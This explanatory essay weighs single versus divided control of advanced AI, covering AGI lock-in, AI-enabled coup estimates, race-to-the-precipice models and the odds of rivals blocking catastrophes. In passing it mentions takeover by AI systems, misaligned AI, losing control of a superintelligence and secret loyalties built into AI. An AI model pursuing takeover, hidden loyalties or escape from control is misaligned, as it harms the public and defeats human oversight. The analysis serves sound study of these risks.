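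One supporter of a single ruler puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. These are guesses, and the supporter found almost no earlier analysis of the question. He or she would prefer to slow or pause AI development, and would be undecided between divided and undivided control if misaligned AI were not a danger. Part of this case for a single ruler is therefore that each extra project is another chance to build a misaligned system, which has nothing to do with the ruler's character.

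The estimate depends heavily on who wins control. Suppose one person in 100 is sadistic, and sadistic people are each ten times as likely as anyone else to become the ruler. The chance of a sadistic ruler is then about 9% (0.1 / 1.09). If they are 30 times as likely, it is about 23%. A ratio that high is possible if decent people refuse to seize power even when they could do it without bloodshed. Supporters answer that an AI adviser might persuade decent people to act by explaining what would happen if they didn't. But an adviser could use the same argument to convince anyone that he was decent and should act.

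Critics also doubt that comfort makes people better. Moral progress often requires hard work and unpleasant emotions, which a ruler with unlimited entertainment could avoid. A three-year-old whose every wish came true probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. The ruler could ask for honest criticism, but he could also ask his system to soften it, or to alter his mind so that he was less likely to ask again. Even an honest system would influence him by choosing which ideas to raise. It might lead one ruler towards Christianity and another towards Confucianism without telling either anything false.

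Physical safety doesn't remove the desire for approval either. Rich people in safe countries still worry about what others think of them. A ruler who could shape every news service and school might find it easier to gain admiration through propaganda than to earn it.

Historical evidence can't settle the question. Blaydes and Chaney's comparison of kings and sultans suggests that sharing power may have made rulers safer, but none of those rulers had the kind of security that supporters of the theory describe. For the same reason, the historical cruelty of kings is only weak evidence against the theory. There is also very little evidence for it.

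Opponents of undivided control think it would create a near-certain danger to avoid a speculative one. Everyone outside the ruling group would depend on its kindness, and opponents see little reason to expect a small elite to be kind. The speculative danger is that someone could build a weapon in a basement that threatens the whole world, and such a weapon may never exist. States have been able to kill huge numbers of people since at least the Mongol conquests, but small groups still can't build nuclear weapons. The most plausible cheap weapons copy themselves, such as engineered germs and computer worms, and defences against these improve as technology does.

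Supporters of undivided control answer that a single exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Neither side can rule out the outcome the other fears, and both would rather avoid the choice, either by not building obedient superintelligence or by building systems that have good values themselves.

### How a tyranny could become permanent

Until now, a dictator's rule has ended no later than his death. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that human-level AI (AGI) could make a regime last for millions of years. The argument has three claims, which depend on different conditions.

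| Claim | What it requires | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed values and goals can survive without any loss | Error correction and copies in many places | The argument seems solid |
| Institutions run by AI can faithfully pursue those values | Enough investment, a solution to alignment and ways to prevent later drift | Somewhat less certain |
| Such an institution can last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions | Agreement by most of the world's economic and military powers to create it and let it defend itself | Strongest for millions of years on Earth; at least 20% that trillions are feasible |

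If an institution keeps three independent copies of a file and each copy has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The institution could also preserve a whole AI mind instead of a written constitution. Unlike readers of the Bible, who can't ask its writers about genetic engineering, a future government could ask the stored AI what its founders would have thought about a new problem.

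The second claim is harder to establish, because an AI system's values might shift as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its opinion. It could also put important questions to many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If some ideas still changed the systems' values, the institution could stop them from considering those ideas, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

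The third claim depends on removing the usual causes of a government's fall. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Soldiers could not desert if AI systems had replaced them. The evidence is mixed on how much ageing matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, living longer would help a dictator much less than having no rivals and needing no human supporters.

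*AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers whether permanent rule is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would choose it. Few people may want an institution they couldn't change later. Supporters of undivided control similarly argue that a ruler with secure power gives up freedom by binding himself. But he could bind everyone else while keeping his own freedom.

A ruler wouldn't have to decide on permanent rule at the start. If he were nervous, he might first secure his government for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries. His subjects might never see a moment when resistance was about to become impossible.

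Sienicki and Sienicki caution that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the ruler's influence becomes harmful and why every means of correction fails. Lock-in could explain why correction fails, but not why the influence becomes harmful, because an institution could preserve good values as easily as bad ones.

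Lock-in does not require a single ruler. Rival factions could lock in a compromise, as the three systems do with Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The compromise could last for millions of years and exclude everyone who had no part in negotiating it.

Some stability would be useful. People might want to protect basic rights permanently while leaving other decisions to voters, and some protection may be necessary to stop a later group from locking in something worse. If the chance of an irreversible tyranny were 0.1% each year, the chance over 1,000 years would be about 63%, so a balance of power that did not reduce the yearly risk would probably fail eventually.

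Even a rule that AI systems must obey the law could make a country too stable. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, lead author on Forethought's paper on coups, accepted that strict obedience to today's law might prevent changes that people would later be glad of. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. An automated army has to do something if a state tries to secede, so whoever designs it will partly settle such conflicts in advance.

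### How likely a coup might be

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He gave a similar figure for a takeover by AI systems themselves. He distinguishes three kinds of coup:

- In a military coup, officers use their forces to seize power abruptly and illegally.
- In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on his or her power, as happened in Venezuela.
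- In a corporate coup, a company uses its control of AI to take over a state. The closest precedents are American fruit companies that helped to overthrow governments in poor countries.

He expects AI companies and governments to gain a great deal of power in any case. He is less sure whether someone would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, and whether the plan would work. He gave each step a chance of about 40%, which makes 16% for both. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a company and a head of state offer separate routes to a coup. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2% to 20% for a takeover by a chief executive covers much the same range, but the two estimates come from people who share many assumptions.

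Davidson considers coups a more important risk than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI, whereas very few people want to kill everyone. Almost every powerful group would also want good defences against an engineered disease. He had not compared the two risks in depth, and his argument assumes that companies test their systems for dangerous uses and restrict access where necessary. The argument about proliferation concerns a later stage, when many owners have systems that can improve themselves.

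Forethought's paper recommends using several suppliers, but Davidson thinks two separate companies would provide much of the available protection against a coup. An army could, for example, let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. Most of the protection might then come from adding a second developer, while each further developer adds to the danger from reckless or cruel owners. A few well-supervised developers might be safer than either a single ruler or a world with a hundred AGIs.

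Divided control of AI inside one country can also protect other countries, even those with no share of that control. Davidson expects competing American companies to charge foreign buyers less for AI than a single owner would, and he thinks many American groups would oppose dominating an ally such as Britain. A dictator could overrule those groups and make every company charge foreigners as much as possible.

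### The race for sole control

A faction must win a contest to gain sole control, and that contest may be more dangerous than either sole or divided control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

In a simple version, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A safety level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

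Suppose the leader has a skill of 1.4, its only rival has 1.1, and both know this. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level. At full enmity, the rival considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster, so it drops its safety to zero and scores 1.1. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below about 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If each team thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6. The rival could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and it would do at least as well by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

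The table gives the average chance of disaster at full enmity if each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because the winner is likely to have a closer rival. Knowledge also makes it more dangerous. When two teams know nothing, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, which isn't worth the risk. But a team that knows its rival is just behind can see that the same cut may decide the race. According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams and enmity are especially harmful when taking risks matters more than skill. If skill in the example ranges only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster for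 two teams that know nothing rises from 0% to 50%.

In the model, a team with no rival would choose full safety. This supports having fewer developers, provided they can merge or agree to stop racing, but it doesn't support racing to become the only developer. The model ends when a team wins, so a safe victory by a tyrant counts as a success.

The finding about knowledge, like Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's point about openness, applies only to rivals that can't make agreements.

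*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The case for racing depends on two assumptions: that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that both governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that each country would have reason to attack the other's project, and that the winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army.

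They also argue that the United States could win a race meant to protect it from Chinese authoritarianism and still end up under an authoritarian government of its own. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any opposition inside the United States. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A race would make this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, which would leave Congress, the courts and the public little chance to decide whom the system should obey.

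This argument is a strong reply to people who want sole American control to save democracy, but a weaker one to people who would accept a benevolent ruler to prevent extinction. It also depends on the first system giving its owner a sudden and enormous advantage. If the benefits of AI spread gradually, other countries could keep up, and perhaps other groups inside the United States could too.

A government that understands these dangers may still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system.

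Katzke and Futerman think a verified agreement could prevent this, because the countries face a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

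The required trust rises quickly if winning looks more attractive. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, each country must think the other is at least 50% likely to hold back. If it is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough. A president who expected to control the system personally might value victory far more than the public would, so this danger to democracy could also make an international agreement harder to reach.

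One argument that verification would work is that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This argument is less convincing now that private companies develop the most capable systems as commercial products and use the same kinds of data centre for research and for customers.

### How well the holders can stop one another

The dispute depends on how often rival groups can block each other's attempts at something catastrophic. Suppose ten groups each have a superintelligent system, and each has a 1% chance per year of making such an attempt. If their decisions are independent and every attempt succeeds, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If the other groups block 95% of attempts, it falls to about 10%. None of these figures comes from evidence about real groups.

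| Arrangement | Chance of a catastrophic act within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Ten holders, no attempts blocked | 87% |
| Ten holders, 90% blocked | 18% |
| Ten holders, 95% blocked | 10% |
| Ten holders, 99% blocked | 2% |
| One holder, with the same 1% yearly risk | 18% |
| One secure holder, with a 0.1% yearly risk | 2% |

A single holder of an advanced AI system has nobody to block its dangerous actions. If ten groups held such systems and each was as dangerous as the single holder, the ten would be safer as long as they blocked more than 90% of one another's dangerous actions. A hundred holders would have to block more than 99%, so the argument that proliferation raises risk is much stronger against giving everyone access than against giving it to a handful of supervised groups.

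Supporters of undivided control would say that a secure ruler is less dangerous than a frightened competitor, as in the last row. But a single ruler also brings a risk of permanent tyranny. If that risk is 10%, the combined risk is about 12% (1 − 0.98 × 0.9). The ten holders then do better only if they block more than about 94% of attempts. Someone who considers extinction much worse than tyranny would set that threshold higher.

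The average success rate of the defences can be misleading, because attackers will look for the weakest one. The holders might block 99% of cyberattacks but only half of attacks with engineered diseases. If every attacker knows this and chooses disease, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is about 63%. But good defences could also discourage attempts, which would bring the yearly risk below 1%.

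The result also depends on how long the arrangement has to last. Ten holders that block 95% of attempts face a 10% risk over 20 years but a 63% risk over 200. To keep the risk at about 10% over 200 years, they would have to block 99.5%. The risk that a single ruler turns out to be cruel comes mostly at the beginning, but if he is cruel, his subjects may never get another chance to choose a ruler.
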